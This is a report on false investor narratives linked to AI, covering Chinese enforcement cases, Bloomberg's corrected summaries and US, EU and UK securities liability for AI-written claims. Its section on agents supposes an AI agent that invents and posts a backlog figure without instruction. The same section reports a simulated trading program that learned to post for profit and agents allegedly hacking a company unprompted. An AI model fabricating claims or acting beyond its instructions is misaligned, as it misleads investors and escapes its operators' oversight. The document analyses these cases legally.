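On 1 June 2026 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, of a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four other counts. Institutional Investor reported that prosecutors put his profits at $20 million since 2018. Most of the charges concerned stocks he had sold short, and a few concerned stocks he had promoted and then quickly sold.

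The prosecution focused on what Left told readers about his own trading. According to the original charges, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left*, his recommendations often came with a target price and stated or implied that Citron had a matching position. Prosecutors said he then closed positions quickly while the public still believed he held them. They also accused him of hiding Citron's financial ties to a hedge fund.

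Fenwick calls the case against Left the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on trading instead of false research. The government didn't need to prove that Left's reports were untrue. The first witness, the head of a cannabis company, still testified that Left had published an inaccurate report on the company, according to Law360's *USA v. Left*.

Left's disclaimer said that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that if he already planned to close a position, "may" was misleading and he should have said "will". This is a half-truth, a statement that misleads by leaving something out, and it overlaps with framing bias. In Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, Block argues that the judge's instruction on half-truths wrongly applied a rule for companies' registration statements to a commentator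 who owes his followers no such duty. The distinction deserves an appeals court's attention, but readers could reasonably care whether someone who gives a $20 target plans to buy back shares at $47.

The same reasoning could apply to a short seller who lets an LLM fill in the standard parts of a report. The LLM may generate a target price or a statement of long-term conviction that doesn't match what the seller believes or plans to do. Checking every fact about the company wouldn't reveal this mismatch, because the misleading statement is about the seller.

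Short sellers have already changed their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has added "possibly all". Some investors who finance activist short sellers are waiting for the outcome of an appeal before deciding whether to continue. If they withdraw, this will mainly hurt sellers who publish under their own names and can afford real investigations. Anonymous authors also risk prosecution, but the authorities have to identify them first.

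The verdict may not be final. The jurors used an outdated form and also found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge the judge had thrown out before the trial. Left asked for a mistrial, as Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reported. As of late August 2026, he was due to be sentenced on August 31 and intended to appeal. He faced a maximum of 25 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

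## Documented errors and manipulation cases

Regulators, police and journalists have linked AI to a small number of false or mistaken investor narratives since 2023. The evidence is strongest when the publisher labels the text as AI-written, or when an authority examines accounts, interviews the people involved and finds that AI wrote it. A defendant's claim that AI wrote the text is weaker evidence, since blaming the software is a convenient excuse. An outsider's guess based on the kind of mistake in the text is the weakest.

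### A cabinet meeting in the wrong year

In June 2026 Founder Securities, a Chinese broker, published a report on the housing market under a title about central and local government policies gaining force. Its two analysts wrote that the State Council, China's cabinet, had discussed property at an executive meeting on 7 June and called for, among other things, new measures to reduce the stock of unsold homes and steady the market.

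*AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (经济参考报, Economic Information Daily, 2026) describes how a reporter checked the passage against the government's website and found that it matched the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. The State Council held no executive meeting on 7 June 2026, and the one on 5 June didn't deal with property.

In tests, models often attach a figure to the wrong period, and this is the same kind of error in a statement about policy. It matters more than a typo because it presents a two-year-old announcement as recent news that supports the report's title.

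The evidence that AI caused the error is weak. 经济参考报 reports that many people in the industry suspect AI because a complete and fluent passage with a wrong date looks like a hallucination. But the newspaper also suggests that an AI tool picked up web text in which the date was already wrong. In that case, a model that hallucinated less would have made the same mistake. A person could also have made it without AI, for example by finding an old article dated "June 7" and adding the current year.

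Tian Lihui, who heads the finance school at Nankai University, told the newspaper that brokers should keep a record tracing AI edits to a particular employee. Such a record would probably have settled the question. He also wants to ban AI from directly supplying policy dates and other key data, and to have a person check them.

The error put the report's readers at risk, but the newspaper does not report that it moved a price or that Founder issued a correction. The same article describes a much clearer case of harmful research, with no known use of AI. Two analysts at another broker took 180,000 and 50,000 yuan to produce a report that would draw attention to an electronics company's stock, and a court sentenced both to prison.

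### Bloomberg's corrected summaries

Bloomberg discloses which of its summaries AI wrote. It began placing them on its news articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 summaries that Bloomberg had removed after publication, but it used a Google search, which would miss some.

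An article correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but its AI summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Investors could well trade on the timing of tariffs or the union's position. The correct information was in the article, so the risk was to people and any trading software that read only the bullet points. Neither account mentions an effect on prices.

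Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards, and that its journalists can remove any that don't. If 1% failed and Bloomberg corrected every failure, 36 corrections would imply about 3,600 summaries in less than three months. If Bloomberg published many more than that, either fewer than 1% failed or some failures went uncorrected. The 99% figure also covers more than accuracy, since Bloomberg took down one of the tariff summaries for missing attribution.

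Corrections are a poor guide to framing bias. Readers can report a wrong date, but few notice a missing caveat, and an editor may not consider it an error.

Public corrections of AI summaries of earnings calls are much harder to find, though the summaries probably contain mistakes, given the error rates in tests. Vendors show many of these summaries only to paying clients or inside an app, where they can replace a faulty one without telling anyone. Bloomberg's errors are well known partly because it published them on a news site and then admitted them.

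### Seventeen articles about soda ash

The best-documented case of manipulation with AI-written text involves soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. On 3 August 2026, the securities regulator in China's Sichuan province disclosed a penalty against Sun Zheyuan, a private investor. Sun had used AI tools to write false articles about a soda ash producer and posted them on Baidu's publishing platform while he was trading soda ash futures.

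The figures below come from 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial website, and from Deep News' *Individual Born in 1997 Fined Nearly 500,000 Yuan for Using AI*, which gives the posting times:

| | 28 November 2023 | 30 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | A broken boiler had stopped production for at least six months | An earthquake had damaged the factory |
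| Articles posted | 4 | 13 |
| Time between first and last | 2 hours 2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Views by the next day | 2,061 | 6,733 |
| Views of the most popular article | 1,749 | 2,219 |

The second batch appeared at one article every three and a half minutes. A person could paste the same text 13 times at that speed, but would struggle to write 13 versions. Views per article were almost identical in the two batches, at 515 and 518, so posting about three times as many articles brought about three times as many views. The similar averages could be a coincidence, because one article drew 85% of the views in the first batch. Some people may also have opened several articles and taken them for separate reports.

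Sun worked from rumours that were already online, so the model didn't invent the story but made it look as if more people were reporting it. Some investors asked the company about the claims on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's question-and-answer site, and others reported Sun to the regulator's hotline. The company had a law firm write to him and demand that he stop.

The evidence of AI involvement is strong. The regulator formally found that AI was involved, citing evidence that included interview records and data from the platform, and Sun's reported defence didn't dispute this. He argued that the offence was minor and had no real effect on the market, that he wasn't at fault, and that his trading profits didn't come from the false information. He also cited a mental illness and said the investigation had taken too long. The regulator rejected all of these arguments, confiscated his profit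 of 85,029 yuan (about $12,000) and fined him 400,000 yuan.

It is less clear whether the articles affected the price. When Sun said that they had no effect, the regulator answered that he had disrupted the normal flow of information in the futures market, which does not establish that the price moved. The regulator also counted everything he earned from soda ash futures during the period as illegal profit, so he might have made some or all of the 85,029 yuan without spreading the rumours.

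### Rumours for clicks

Some people who spread false market stories have no position in the market and want only the page views, which platforms pay for. On 20 May 2026, a woman surnamed Wang posted an article about Chinese shares on Toutiao, a news app. Police in Nanbu, a county in Sichuan, found that she had generated its roughly 3,000 characters with a large language model to earn money from traffic, according to *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). They imposed an administrative penalty of undisclosed size, and the article was taken down.

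The evidence of AI use is again fairly strong, since it comes from a police investigation. The evidence of falsehood is harder to assess. Police said Wang had made misleading predictions about the market and distorted the government's securities policy, but their published account doesn't quote her. A wrong prediction isn't necessarily a lie, and a hostile reading of government policy can be an opinion. The case shows that one person can produce a long market commentary for clicks with very little work, but it is weaker evidence that the commentary deceived anyone.

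In a Beijing case, the evidence that AI was involved is the accused writer's own defence. On 29 August 2025, a writer surnamed Feng published an article on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, that falsely reported a large increase in chip orders involving a listed company. Another writer, surnamed Ban, found the article online, rewrote it with added exaggeration and published the new version. Ban later told the Beijing securities regulator that an AI tool had generated the text, that there had been no intent to mislead, and that the only fault was failing to check it.

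The regulator replied that the rewritten article was more misleading than the original and that someone with a following should have foreseen the consequences. In May 2026 it fined Feng 200,000 yuan and Ban 250,000. Their illegal gains were 119.83 and 173.70 yuan respectively, which look more like page-view income than trading profits. 第一财经 describes the Beijing case as another involving AI-generated text, but Ban had a reason to blame the software, and the published account does not connect AI with Feng's original. If Ban's plea was true, it is a small example of a model making a false story stronger while rewriting it.

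### Does the fine outweigh the gain?

Sun's fine was nearly five times his profit, which sounds like an ample deterrent. Whether it is depends on his chance of being caught, *q*. If he escaped, he would keep 85,000 yuan. If the regulator caught him, he would lose that money and pay 400,000 more. His expected result was

(1 − *q*) × 85,000 − *q* × 400,000

This is zero when *q* = 85,000 / 485,000, or 17.5%. The fine outweighs the gain only if the chance of being caught is higher than that.

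Nobody knows the real chance. The formula also assumes that Sun was sure to profit, when he might have lost money on his trades, and it leaves out legal costs and the publication of his name. Those would all make the scheme less attractive, but delay would make it more attractive, because he had the use of the money for 32 months before the regulator disclosed its decision.

The break-even chance varies enormously with the size of the gain. Under China's Securities Law, someone who earns less than 200,000 yuan from spreading false information pays a fine of between 200,000 and 2 million yuan. Above that level, the fine is between one and ten times the gain. Regulators punished Sun under a separate law on futures, so the last two rows below are hypothetical cases involving shares:

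| Case | Gain (yuan) | Fine (yuan) | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 173.70 | 250,000 | 0.07% |
| Sun | 85,029 | 400,000 | 17.5% |
| Large scheme, maximum fine | 1 million | 10 million | 9.1% |
| Large scheme, minimum fine | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |

For someone seeking page views, even a tiny risk of being caught and fined should far outweigh the gain from publishing a false article. Ban published one anyway, perhaps without knowing the law or without thinking of the article as false information. The fine can't deter people who don't expect it to apply to them. If the regulator keeps fines near the minimum, a large scheme has a better expected return, and the person running it is also more likely to have calculated that return.

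If an LLM lets someone publish 20 rumours in the time that one used to take, the fine also has to deter all 20 attempts. An author who thinks each rumour carries an independent 5% chance of a penalty would expect a 64% chance of at least one penalty over 20 rumours, but may profit from a dozen before the first one. Confiscating those profits would help only if investigators could link the earlier rumours to the same person.

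### AI as the bait

AI features in several recent US investment frauds mainly as something the fraudsters claimed to have. On 29 September 2026, the SEC sued two companies called Cryptoaiml, alleging that they took about $12.5 million from more than 300 people through WhatsApp groups and a fake trading platform. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) recounts how someone in one group posed as the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities, using biographical details copied from the firm's website. An "assistant" claimed to be a Harvard graduate from Miami. The group's organizers advertised AI-generated trading signals with a "98% accuracy rate".

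Some of the promotional text was allegedly produced by copying a real person's profile and adding invented promises. The allegations don't include a claim that a language model wrote it. A model would obviously be useful to fraudsters who run long conversations with hundreds of people, but it is a guess that one was used here. No court has ruled on the case.

An earlier case against three similar platforms and four investment clubs supports the same conclusion. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) alleges that the clubs' leaders "falsely claimed" that their trading tips came from AI. Some of the advertisements did use AI, in deepfake videos of well-known financiers. But two of the platforms described their security in nearly identical words and published the same articles about crypto. This looks like copying and pasting, since an LLM could easily have given each website its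 own wording.

The SEC says that no trading took place on the platforms, so there was no market price to distort. Investors lost their money to theft. The harm to market integrity would be more direct if similar chat groups promoted real stocks. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, mentions that apparent WhatsApp schemes have stoked volatile trading in the smallest listed companies, but it doesn't link those schemes to AI-written messages.

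### Why the known cases are small and clumsy

Most cases in which an authority found that AI wrote a market rumour come from China. That may reflect enforcement more than where people write such rumours. China's securities regulator has made market rumours a priority and works with the police and the internet regulator to tackle them, according to Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news*. Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the authorities shut down and penalized a batch of accounts for spreading false information and illegally promoting stocks. An American investigator who can prove that a statement was false has less reason to establish which software drafted it, so similar cases outside China may never mention AI.

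Sun was also easy to catch because he posted 13 similar articles from one account in 42 minutes and traded the product he was writing about. More careful manipulators might never come to the regulator's attention, so the known cases could give a badly distorted picture of manipulation overall. Suppose 100 clumsy schemes earn 50,000 yuan each and 10 careful ones earn 5 million each. If the authorities catch 20% of the clumsy schemes and 5% of the careful ones, clumsy schemes will account for about 98% of the known cases but only 9% of the money earned by all the schemes.

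People also have reasons to blame AI. An analyst may prefer blaming faulty software to admitting carelessness, a defendant may hope that blaming software makes an act seem less deliberate, and a news outlet gets a better headline. So some of the errors and rumours that people attribute to AI probably had little to do with it, while many AI-written ones go unnoticed.

None of these cases includes a measured effect on prices. Sun's would be the easiest to study, since the regulator recorded his posting times to the second. A researcher could compare soda ash futures with contracts for other industrial materials in the hours after he posted each batch. But his articles drew 8,794 views in total, very few for a national futures market, and they copied rumours that were already circulating. Those rumours might have caused any price jump that night, and a small effect from his articles would be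 indistinguishable from ordinary price movements.

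## Who is liable under securities law for AI-written claims

The Chinese regulator fined Sun over the soda ash articles without having to show that they moved the price. An American investor seeking compensation for a false investor narrative has to prove much more.

Suppose the toolmaker's shares trade at $50. A broker uses an LLM to draft a research note, and the LLM's draft includes a made-up order backlog of $310 million. The company doesn't publish its backlog. One of the broker's analysts signs the note without noticing the error, the broker publishes it, and the shares rise to $55. Three days later a reader points out the error, the broker withdraws the note, and the shares fall back to $50.

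### What an investor has to prove

Rule 10b-5, the main US ban on securities fraud, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. Part (a) bans schemes to defraud, part (b) bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading, and part (c) bans conduct that operates as a fraud. All three apply only in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The SEC and private investors can both enforce the rule.

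An investor must first show that a statement was false or misleading. The backlog claim easily qualifies, but framing bias is less clear. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can violate part (b), but silence alone doesn't. If the note presented the toolmaker's 3% revenue growth as a sign of rising demand and left out the 2% underlying fall, an investor could call it a half-truth. If the note didn't discuss growth, leaving out the fall would be silence alone.

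The broker's Buy rating is an opinion, and opinions can mislead too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be false if the speaker doesn't believe it. The case concerned a different provision, but appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. That reasoning could matter when an LLM writes "we believe the shares are undervalued" and nobody at the broker has formed a view.

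The false statement also has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the information available. The invented backlog is clearly material because it equals three quarters of the toolmaker's quarterly revenue. A wrong founding date would not be material, and neither would some of the errors that Luo and colleagues counted in AI-written memos.

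The connection with trading is easy to show even if the broker never traded, because the broker wrote the note for people deciding whether to trade.

Reliance is harder to prove, since most people who bought at $55 never read the note. The Supreme Court lets them presume reliance if the stock trades in an efficient market, on the theory that they relied on a price that reflected the note. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, confirmed that this presumption also covers analysts' statements. The broker can rebut the presumption by proving that the note didn't affect the price. The market for a thinly traded stock may not count as efficient, so investors in the small companies most exposed to false posts could find it hardest to sue as a group.

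The investor must also have lost money because of the falsehood. Someone who bought 100 shares at $55 and kept them through the correction lost $500, while someone who sold at $55 before the correction lost nothing. If the toolmaker had also reported poor results that day and the shares had dropped to $47, the buyer would be down $8 a share but could recover only the $5 that came from the false backlog. Federal law also caps damages at the difference between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the correction. If the shares rebounded and averaged $53 over that period, the buyer could claim at most $2 a share.

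The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. But under Rule 10b-5, both the SEC and private investors have to prove scienter, the required state of mind. Most of the legal argument about AI is about scienter.

### When ignorance is a defence

The Supreme Court has defined scienter as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". National Law Review's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* (2024) quotes this definition and asks whether it can apply to a disclosure that AI drafted. In the toolmaker example, the analyst signed the note, so a court can examine the analyst's state of mind. The analyst believed the backlog was real, which rules out intent, so the remaining question is whether the analyst was reckless.

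In a case about Deutsche Bank's internal controls (available from FindLaw), the Second Circuit described recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care", when the danger was either known to the defendant or too obvious to miss. The court added that investors can show recklessness where defendants "failed to review or check information that they had a duty to monitor".

An older case suggests how this standard might apply to a broker that overlooks a fabricated figure. In 2000 a hoaxer got Internet Wire, a press release service, to publish a fake release with bad news about the technology company Emulex. Bloomberg repeated the news, and the shares collapsed. Investors sued both publishers, arguing that typing errors and inconsistent names should have exposed the hoax. In *Hart v. Internet Wire, Inc.* (2002), the Second Circuit rejected the claim because missing those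 signs suggested "carelessness or haste" rather than recklessness. The broker's position is somewhat worse than Internet Wire's, since its own tool produced the false figure and industry rules require it to check its research.

These are reasonable predictions for variations on the example:

| What happened at the broker | Probable result under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| The analyst checked most of the figures but missed the backlog | Negligence at most, so no fraud |
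| Nobody checked the figures, but the tool had a good record | Uncertain, though probably still negligence |
| Nobody checked, and managers knew that the tool had invented figures in earlier notes | A plausible case of recklessness |
| A reviewer questioned the backlog, and the analyst published it without looking it up | A strong case of recklessness |
| The analyst knew the figure was false | Intent |

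Answers about who is liable for AI-written claims are only predictions because courts have had little chance to rule on AI-written text. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) found that AI-related cases had risen to more than a dozen a year. The consultancy's definition covers misrepresentations of what a company's AI can do, failures to disclose AI risks, and algorithm failures, but it has no separate category for false statements written by AI.

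Publishing unchecked output from a language model is probably not always reckless, even though brokers now know that these models sometimes invent figures. Analysts make mistakes too, and knowing that errors happen doesn't make the danger in a particular note obvious. An investor has a much stronger argument for recklessness when the whole recommendation depends on the unchecked figure, or when the broker's own tests had shown a high error rate.

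An investor may never see those tests. A private complaint has to include facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, and the broker usually doesn't have to hand over documents until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The federal district court in New Hampshire called the pleading requirements demanding but "not insurmountable". They could be unusually hard to meet for AI-written text, because the broker holds all the prompts, drafts and review records needed to distinguish carelessness from recklessness.

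### Who made the statement, and who spread it

Rule 10b-5(b) applies only to whoever "makes" a false statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered fund prospectuses that an investment adviser had helped to write. The prospectuses suggested that the adviser would curb market timing, a form of rapid trading that harms a fund's other investors, but the adviser allegedly had secret deals to allow the practice. The court held, by five votes to four, that the adviser hadn't made the statements, because the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over what it contains and whether to communicate it. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts the words but doesn't control what the speaker says.

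Under this test the broker made the claim about the backlog. The analyst probably did too, because a name on a statement is strong evidence of who made it. A junior colleague who ran the model and passed the draft along probably didn't, and neither did the vendor that supplied the tool. Justice Breyer's dissent would have allowed courts to find that several people made a statement together, which would have put vendors at greater risk of liability.

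People can be liable for spreading a false statement that someone else made. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), a banker had emailed investors text supplied by his boss, which claimed that a waste-to-energy company had $10 million in "confirmed assets". The banker knew that the company had written off its intangible assets and had total assets of about $370,000. The court held that knowingly sending false statements to investors, with intent to defraud, can violate parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5 even if somebody else made them. It added that liability would typically be inappropriate for someone only marginally involved, such as a mailroom clerk.

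A salesman at the broker might learn that the backlog is invented and email the note to clients anyway. The analyst, who is the statement's maker, still believes the figure and so may not have committed fraud. The SEC can pursue people who help someone else break the law, but only if that other person broke it. Justice Breyer pointed out in the *Lorenzo* majority opinion that, without the court's ruling, someone who knowingly spread a false statement could escape liability whenever its maker lacked intent. AI could make such cases more common, because honest people may sign AI-written text without knowing it is false.

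In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, a student note from New York University, Choudhuri argues that scheme liability covers AI both as a tool and as an "active disseminator". Choudhuri is right about AI as a tool, but treating it as a disseminator is doubtful because *Lorenzo* depends on the disseminator's intent to defraud, and someone still has to have that intent.

### Negligence is enough for the SEC

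Section 17(a) of the Securities Act is easier for the SEC to use. Subsection (2) bans obtaining money or property through a material untrue statement or half-truth, and subsection (3) bans business practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that neither requires scienter. The SEC therefore has to show only that the broker failed to take reasonable care. Publishing a $310 million backlog figure without finding it in any company document would probably count as such a failure.

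Section 17(a) covers only the offer or sale of securities, and under subsection (2) the SEC has to identify money or property that the defendant obtained. For a broker, that could be commissions from clients who bought after reading the note. Someone who posted the same backlog on a forum and earned nothing would be harder to hold liable. Most courts don't let private investors sue under Section 17(a), so the SEC may be able to penalize the broker where investors would lose their own lawsuit.

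WilmerHale's *Final Decision in Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) suggests that the SEC could use *Lorenzo*'s reasoning to pursue, under subsection (3), people who carelessly spread other people's false statements. An app that automatically republished the broker's note as a short digest might then be at risk. This is a law firm's prediction, and *Lorenzo* involved only knowing conduct.

### What the analyst certifies

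Under the SEC's Regulation AC, a broker's research report must include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects his or her own views of the securities and companies. The analyst must also state whether any part of his or her pay depends on the specific recommendations or views, and give details if it does.

The certification covers the analyst's views, not every fact in the report. If the analyst sincerely likes the toolmaker, the certificate on the faulty note is true even though the backlog figure is false. It is more troubling if an analyst lets a model choose the rating and write the argument, then signs without thinking about the company. That analyst may be certifying a view he or she doesn't hold, even if every figure in the report is correct.

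Regulation AC also defines a research analyst as a natural person primarily responsible for preparing the report's content. A broker can use an LLM as long as a person takes that responsibility. If a broker published reports with no human involvement, as AIBNKO claims to do, it would be hard to see who could sign the certificate. The regulation applies to brokers, dealers and people associated with them, so an independent website can publish the same text without a certificate.

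FINRA Rule 2210 requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced and to give a sound basis for evaluating the facts. A broker can't distribute a communication that it "knows or has reason to know" contains a material falsehood. The rule could therefore cover a framing problem, such as the missing 2% fall, that would be hard to prove as fraud. The law firm Covington notes that a chatbot's answers to customers can also count as communications under FINRA's rules, depending on who receives them.

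Rule 2241 covers research on shares. A broker must have written policies reasonably designed to ensure that purported facts come from reliable information and that each recommendation has a reasonable basis. It also can't distribute another firm's research if it has reason to know that the research is unreliable, which makes it harder to blame a vendor. FINRA can fine a broker that breaks these rules. Investors generally can't sue for a breach, but they can cite the rules as evidence that the broker had a duty to check.

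Investment advisers, who manage money or give advice for a fee, have a fiduciary duty to their clients. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of that duty, they must investigate enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who bought the toolmaker's shares for a client because of the note, after reading only one AI summary, would find the purchase hard to defend. The SEC can bring some cases against advisers for negligence alone.

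### Newsletters and paid promotion

The publisher of a newsletter that prints the same false backlog has far fewer duties. The law that regulates investment advisers excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his company's registration because of his criminal convictions. The court emphasized that the newsletters offered impersonal, disinterested commentary to the public on a regular schedule, and that Lowe didn't time issues to particular market events.

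An AI-written newsletter that sends every subscriber the same text each Friday could meet these conditions. A chatbot that examines a customer's portfolio and recommends the toolmaker probably couldn't, because its advice is personal. It is less clear whether a service that writes a separate note for each reader could. The Supreme Court had no reason to consider such services in 1985, when tailoring a newsletter to thousands of subscribers was impractical.

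The exclusion removes an adviser's duties but doesn't permit fraud. The newsletter makes its own statement when it publishes the backlog claim, so Rule 10b-5 still applies. But without a certification or a FINRA rule to cite, an investor has less evidence that the newsletter had a duty to check the claim. This makes recklessness harder to prove, so the publishers with the weakest review may be the hardest to sue for relying on an LLM.

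Under Section 17(b) of the Securities Act, anyone paid by an issuer, underwriter or dealer to publicize a security must disclose the payment and its amount. This duty applies even if the article is accurate. If the toolmaker secretly paid the newsletter $20,000 for a favourable article, the newsletter would break the law whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

Section 17(b) covers payments from issuers, underwriters and dealers. A hedge fund that owns the toolmaker's shares, or has sold them short, usually isn't any of these, so its payment may fall outside the section. Hiding the payment could still make the article a misleading half-truth under Rule 10b-5.

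### A company's own release

If the toolmaker's own staff use an LLM to write the quarterly press release, and the company itself publishes the invented backlog, the company is clearly the maker of the statement. A claim of ignorance is also less believable, because the company can check its orders in its own records.

A plaintiff would still have to connect the false statement to someone's state of mind. The Second Circuit generally looks for a person whose scienter it can attribute to the company. The Seventh Circuit has accepted that some falsehoods are so dramatic that the plaintiff doesn't have to identify a particular person at the start of the case. Its example was General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. The court reasoned that officials who knew the truth would have approved such an announcement. The toolmaker's backlog might be large enough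 to support the same inference, but a growth rate of 4.6% instead of 3% probably wouldn't be.

Forecasts have more protection. If the release had predicted a $310 million backlog for next year, the company could usually avoid private liability if it included meaningful warnings, or if investors couldn't prove that anyone knew the forecast was false. Proving recklessness wouldn't be enough. The rule can therefore protect an AI-written forecast that nobody examined, which seems odd, because Congress wrote it to encourage managers to share their own expectations.

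The rules are much stricter for registration statements, the documents that companies file to sell new securities. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company is liable for material errors in a registration statement even if nobody was at fault. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. Choudhuri proposes strict liability when companies use autonomous AI without safeguards to prepare these documents for a stock market listing, but Section 11 already imposes strict liability on the company itself.

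### The model's developer

The developer of the LLM had no say over whether the broker published the note, so its position looks much like that of the speechwriter in *Janus*. Reed Smith (2019), a law firm, explains that *Janus* still applies after *Lorenzo* to people who neither make nor disseminate a false statement. The SEC could accuse the developer of assisting a fraud, but would have to prove that the developer knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help to someone who committed one. Selling a general-purpose model to a broker falls well short of that standard.

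A developer is more exposed to liability when an investor asks its chatbot directly about the toolmaker. No broker relays the answer, and the developer runs the service that delivers it. The developer might count as the maker or disseminator of the statement, though courts haven't settled this. Scienter would still be hard to prove, since the developer's staff never saw the answer and developers usually warn users about errors.

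The FAIRR Act, a 2023 US Senate bill that Congress didn't pass, would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) explains that the bill would have treated the provider as having the state of mind that fraud law requires. Choudhuri notes an exception for providers that took reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

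The Regulatory Review objects that state-of-mind requirements partly reflect whether someone could have avoided the harm. This is persuasive for the toolmaker note, because the broker could have looked for the backlog and the developer didn't know the note existed. It is less persuasive when a defect affects every user. If training taught a model to insert operating cash flow figures, as happened in Li and Liu's experiment, the developer would be much better placed to fix the problem than thousands of brokers working separately.

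### An agent that posts without instruction

In all of these examples, a person decides to publish. Suppose instead that the broker gives an AI agent access to its social media account and tells the agent to increase interest in the broker's research. The agent invents the $310 million backlog and posts it, though nobody asked for the claim or read it first. Byrd's simulated trading program learned to post for profit without instructions to mislead anyone, which makes this scenario more plausible.

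Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarizes the second in a series of articles on this problem by Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm. Hall argues that liability "rests on the ability to attribute conduct to human actors" and assess their intent. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, and asks what could substitute for scienter if something similar happened in the securities markets. A lawsuit over the attack claims that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, while OpenAI calls the suit without merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). It isn't a securities case, but it may show how willing courts are to attribute an agent's actions to a company.

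Others share Hall's concern. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes law professor Tom Lin's view that securities law was designed to police people with discernible bad intentions and is hard to apply to opaque algorithms. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes when they can't prove a criminal state of mind.

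The main reply is Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026), which argues that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state, because courts infer it from conduct, attribute employees' intent to companies, and hold people to contracts based on what their words reasonably conveyed. The paper proposes treating an AI system as an agent without legal personhood and attributing its conduct to the people or companies behind it. A court would consider how far the system departed from its instructions, whether it persisted towards a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was operating.

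Their approach seems right about who should be responsible for the post. The agent used the broker's account, and the broker could have required approval or switched the agent off, so the broker is probably the maker under *Janus*. But the approach doesn't fully solve the problem of scienter. A court can attribute an employee's intent to a company because the employee has intent. With an AI agent, the court would first have to treat goal-directed behaviour as equivalent to intent. The Supreme Court based the scienter requirement on the wording of the statute, so judges may have less freedom to take that step than they have in contract law.

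A court could avoid it by examining the decision to deploy the agent. If the broker knew that the agent had invented figures in testing and still let it post without approval, the broker's own recklessness might be enough. If the broker tested the agent sensibly and had no warning, the broker may have been neither reckless nor negligent. Hall is right that existing US law leaves a gap there, but the gap is narrower than his question suggests. It concerns who should pay for an accident that a careful company didn't foresee, which fraud law was not designed to decide.

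Some legislatures have started to restrict the defence that an AI acted autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, by Lee, Ryan and colleagues at the law firm Jones Walker (2026), describes a California law, AB 316, that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. The law preserves other defences and doesn't create strict liability. An investor who sues a broker for fraud under federal law must still prove scienter, even if the broker offers no defence. Lee, Ryan and colleagues also cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but that case was a consumer dispute about misrepresentation and didn't require proof of fraud.

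Choudhuri proposes a sliding scale of liability, stricter for systems with more autonomy and less human supervision. This would remove the incentive a pure scienter rule gives brokers to ignore their agents' posts, since a broker that never looks at the posts never learns that they are false. Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of relying on case-by-case enforcement, according to Davis Polk.

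### "Ought to have known" in the EU and Britain

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats spreading false or misleading information about a security as market manipulation if the person responsible "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading, and if the information is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Britain kept this wording after it left the EU.

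The broker in the toolmaker example would have a weak defence. A careful broker would have looked for the backlog in the company's documents and found no mention of it, so this broker ought to have known. A regulator doesn't have to show that the broker intended to deceive anyone or was reckless.

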